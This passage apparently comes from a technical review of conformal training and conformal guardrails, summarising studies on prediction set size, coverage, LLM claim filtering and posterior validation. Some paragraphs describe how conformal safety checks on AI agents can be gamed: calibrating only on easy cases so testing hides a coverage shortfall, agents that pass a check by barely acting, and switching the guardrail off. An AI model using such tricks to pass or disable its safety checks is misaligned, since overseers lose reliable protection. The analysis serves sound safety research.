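Set size alone can also be too weak a signal for training a large network. Correia and colleagues trained a network from scratch on CIFAR100. At 99 per cent coverage, its sets averaged 19.7 labels with ordinary training and 32.8 with the basic conformal loss. They also derived new losses from upper bounds on the conditional entropy H(Y | X). The best of these, which also uses the probabilities the model gives to labels inside and outside the set, reduced the average to 14.6. At 90 per cent coverage, the advantage over ordinary training shrank from 26 to 5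 per cent. The ordinary loss also bounds the conditional entropy, so ordinary training already pushes the model in a similar direction.

Shi, Shahrokhi and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training*, learn the threshold gradually throughout training, because a threshold from a single batch is noisy. Their sets were 20 per cent smaller on average than those of the best earlier method. Most of this gain came from Caltech-101, an image dataset where the sets shrank by about half. On CIFAR100 the average reduction was about 1 per cent, and one combination of network and score gave sets about 9 per cent larger.

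On Caltech-101, some average set sizes at 90 per cent coverage were as low as 0.90 labels. At that average, at least a tenth of the sets must be empty, and a guardrail could not use an empty set.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2025) weights each training example by the rank of its true label, because the average rank limits the average set size. It reports sets 21 per cent smaller on average than those from earlier conformal training. These studies all train classifiers, so they do not measure how conformal training would affect an amortized posterior over parameters.

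### Training only the score

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, apply the same idea to filters that delete doubtful claims. They leave the language model unchanged and use a method they call boosting to learn a weighted combination of four confidence scores that maximizes the number of claims kept after calibration. To train the weights, they need to know how the threshold changes with them. The threshold comes from a regression that passes exactly through a few calibration scores, so they can compute its derivative from the derivatives of those scores.

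On medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, boosting raised the average share of claims kept from 24 to 39 per cent at a 90 per cent target. The comparison filter used only one of the four scores, so part of the gain may come from the extra scores rather than from training through the conformal step. The gain is much larger than Kotte's gain from combining scores, but in both cases the model that wrote the answers made as many errors as before.

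### Cheaper ways to make sets smaller

The simplest way to shrink the sets is to raise α, which lowers the coverage target. In the guardrail example with slope 0.5 and 99.9 per cent coverage, replacing the poor posterior with the exact one raises the share of permitted actions from 3 to 31 per cent. Keeping the poor posterior and lowering the coverage target to 90 per cent raises the share to 52 per cent. The guardrail can then no longer certify a risk below 10 per cent, but a developer who cares mainly about permitted actions gains more from lowering the coverage target than from using the exact posterior.

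Classifiers show a similar trade-off. In *Class Adaptive Conformal Training*, Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a version of CIFAR100 in which some classes were rare. At 99 per cent coverage, sets averaged 16.9 labels with ordinary training and 12.1 with the best conformal training method. Lowering the target to 95 per cent reduced the ordinary network's average to 12.5 labels without retraining.

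Cherian and colleagues lower the guarantee separately for each question. Their level-adaptive method predicts the error rate needed to keep at least 70 per cent of the claims and reports the resulting probability to the user. For a question about the shingles vaccine, filtering at a 90 per cent guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while filtering at 63 per cent kept almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50 to 85 per cent.

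These probabilities are calibrated. For example, among answers with a stated probability between 70 and 75 per cent, the share without a false claim matches the average stated probability. Calibration can help a reader decide how much to trust an answer, but it does not reduce the uncertainty. In one of Cherian and colleagues' simulations, the method limits intervals to a length of 500, although the noise has a standard deviation of up to 1,000. At the noisiest inputs, an interval of that length can cover at most 20 per cent of outcomes. A guardrail with a 63 per cent guarantee would have to allow for a 37 per cent chance that its set misses the truth.

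A developer can also get shorter intervals by calibrating on easier cases. In the example where half of the inputs have standard deviation 1 and half have standard deviation 2, with distance from the centre as the score, calibrating on all inputs gives intervals of length 5.23. Calibrating only on the inputs with standard deviation 1 reduces the length to 3.29, but coverage across all inputs falls to 74 per cent. If the developer also tests only on those inputs, measured coverage is still 90 per cent, so the test doesn't reveal the shortfall.

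An agent can pass a conformal safety check by doing very little. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated robot's control policy together with a model of its motion and a network that predicts the size of the conformal intervals. The training rewards task performance, small intervals and predicted states that stay within safe limits. In a pole-balancing task, this method could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while no alternative had a useful guarantee beyond 20. In the drone tasks, some alternatives also had long safety guarantees, because their drones had learned to stay almost in place and earned hardly any reward.

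Ma and colleagues trained all the components together, so their comparison with the alternatives does not isolate the effect of a better motion model. Their guarantee also assumes 90 per cent coverage from every starting state, whereas conformal calibration provides it only on average. Even with this assumption, their settings cap the guaranteed probability of safety at 83 per cent, however good the model is.

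Finally, a developer can switch the guardrail off. In the guardrail example, this would let the agent take every action, including the 16 per cent that cause harm. The incentive to improve inference is therefore strongest when someone else sets α, chooses the calibration data and requires the guardrail to stay on. These experiments show how much a developer would gain from each response, but not which response developers choose.

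### Hard cases pay for small averages

Minimizing average set size can reduce coverage of the hardest inputs, even with the exact posterior. Suppose that 90 per cent of inputs are easy, with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 per cent are hard, with a standard deviation of 100. Covering each group at 90 per cent requires an average interval length of 36. The shortest sets with 90 per cent coverage overall have an average length of only 6, because they cover almost all of the easy inputs and only 2 per cent of the hard ones. A guardrail that used these sets would have almost no protection on the hard inputs.

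Cherian and colleagues found the same effect in the simulation with uneven noise. Training for small average size shortened some intervals but gave extremely poor coverage at the noisiest inputs. When they instead required the right coverage across a range of input features during training, coverage was close to the target everywhere.

Earlier methods penalize large sets equally for every class, so common classes dominate training. To help rare classes, Marani and colleagues give each class its own penalty, which grows while that class's sets remain too large. The table shows their results on CIFAR100 with rare classes, at 90 per cent coverage, using the probability score. The coverage gap measures how far coverage within the classes is from 90 per cent.

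| Training method | Average set size | Coverage gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.30 | 6.9 |
| Stutz and colleagues | 7.84 | 6.3 |
| Shi and colleagues | 4.21 | 4.9 |
| Separate class penalties | 3.03 | 4.5 |

Both measures improved, so reducing the average set size does not have to make coverage more uneven. But a coverage gap of 4.5 points remains, and the class penalties do not guarantee coverage for any class.

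Calibrating each group separately provides such a guarantee, but usually makes the sets larger. Correia and colleagues divided the handwritten characters in EMNIST into digits, capitals and lower-case letters. Separate calibration increased the average set size from 2.06 to 2.32 labels with the probability score, but reduced it from 3.37 to 2.68 with the cumulative score. The effect on size therefore depends on how comparable the scores already are across groups.

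Language-model filters meet their error targets by removing text. Cherian and colleagues filtered short biographies so that, with 90 per cent probability, at most three false claims remained. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Calibrating for page views brought the error rate close to the target in every group, but kept fewer claims about obscure people.

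Conformal training can also control which values appear together in a set. This matters for a guardrail because one dangerous value in the set can block an action. Stutz and colleagues penalized sets that contained natural objects when the true label was a human-made one. On CIFAR100, the share of such sets fell from 40 to 16 per cent, but the average set grew from fewer than 11 labels to 16.5.

### Improving the inference itself

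Set size is an incomplete test of a posterior because calibration hides errors that leave the ranking unchanged. Those errors matter if the developer also uses the posterior to calculate, say, an average probability of harm. Bansal, Chen and Scott (2025) test the posterior directly in *The surprising strength of weak classifiers for validating neural posterior estimates*. They train a classifier to distinguish simulated pairs of parameters and observations from pairs whose parameters come from the approximate posterior, then rank its score for each approximate pair among its scores for simulated pairs. If the posterior is exact, all ranks are equally likely, and a standard statistical test can detect departures from this.

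The test's false-alarm rate is correct even if the classifier is poor, for the same reason that conformal coverage does not depend on the base model. In an example with an approximation shifted by half a standard deviation, Bansal and colleagues moved the classifier's decision boundary from its best position. The usual test, based on classification accuracy, quickly lost power to detect the error, while the rank-based test was unaffected. A classifier that used only the irrelevant variable detected the error no more often than the 5 per cent false-alarm rate. A failed test shows that the posterior is wrong, but not whether the error enlarges the conformal sets.

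Developers have several ways to improve a poor posterior, but researchers have measured the effect on set size for only some of them.

| Remedy | Measured reduction in set size | Main cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many simulations | 27% on Two Moons, 4% on the Gaussian mixture | Simulator time |
| Forward KL instead of the ELBO | 43% on the ARCH time series | Needs simulated pairs for training |
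| Combining 18 classifiers | 23% on CIFAR10 | Every input goes through 18 networks |
| Conservative training | No comparison at equal coverage | May need tuning or many more simulations |
| Importance sampling or MCMC | Apparently none published | Extra computation for every observation |

The ensemble figure comes from Stutz and colleagues, who trained a small network to combine the outputs of 18 classifiers. At 99 per cent coverage, the average set size fell from 3.10 labels for the individual classifiers to 2.40 for the combination. Adding conformal training reduced it only to 2.35, so nearly all the gain came from combining the models. For neural posteriors, Patel and colleagues discuss ensembles as a way to improve coverage before calibration. They note that ensembles do not guarantee coverage and require much more computation for both training and inference.

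Extra information can help more than using the existing data better. When Correia and colleagues gave the EMNIST classifier information about whether each character was a digit, a capital or a lower-case letter, its average set size fell from 2.06 labels to 1.06. Such information reduces uncertainty that even an exact posterior would have, but it has to be available for new inputs.

Importance sampling corrects an approximate posterior by drawing parameters from it and weighting each draw by p(θ | x)/q(θ | x). The developer needs to compute the prior and the likelihood, but not the constant that scales their product. With enough draws, the weighted draws recover the exact posterior, but many simulators do not provide a likelihood that can be computed.

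A poor approximation can require a very large number of draws. In the Gaussian example with slope 0.5, 1,000 weighted draws are equivalent to about 430 draws from the true posterior at x = 1, but only about 34 at x = 2. If a normal approximation has the right centre but less than 71 per cent of the correct standard deviation, the variance of the weights is infinite. If q is N(5, 1) while the posterior has a second peak at −5, only about one draw in 3.5 million falls below zero, so the weights cannot recover the missing peak in practice. Drawing some parameter values from the prior can help, but becomes inefficient when there are many parameters.

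MCMC can start from the approximate posterior and move towards the true one, although a chain that starts at one peak may take a very long time to reach another. Either correction reduces the speed that made amortized inference attractive. A developer could limit the extra computation by correcting the posterior only for actions that the guardrail would otherwise block. To keep the conformal guarantee, the developer would then have to calibrate the whole procedure, including the rule for when to run the correction.
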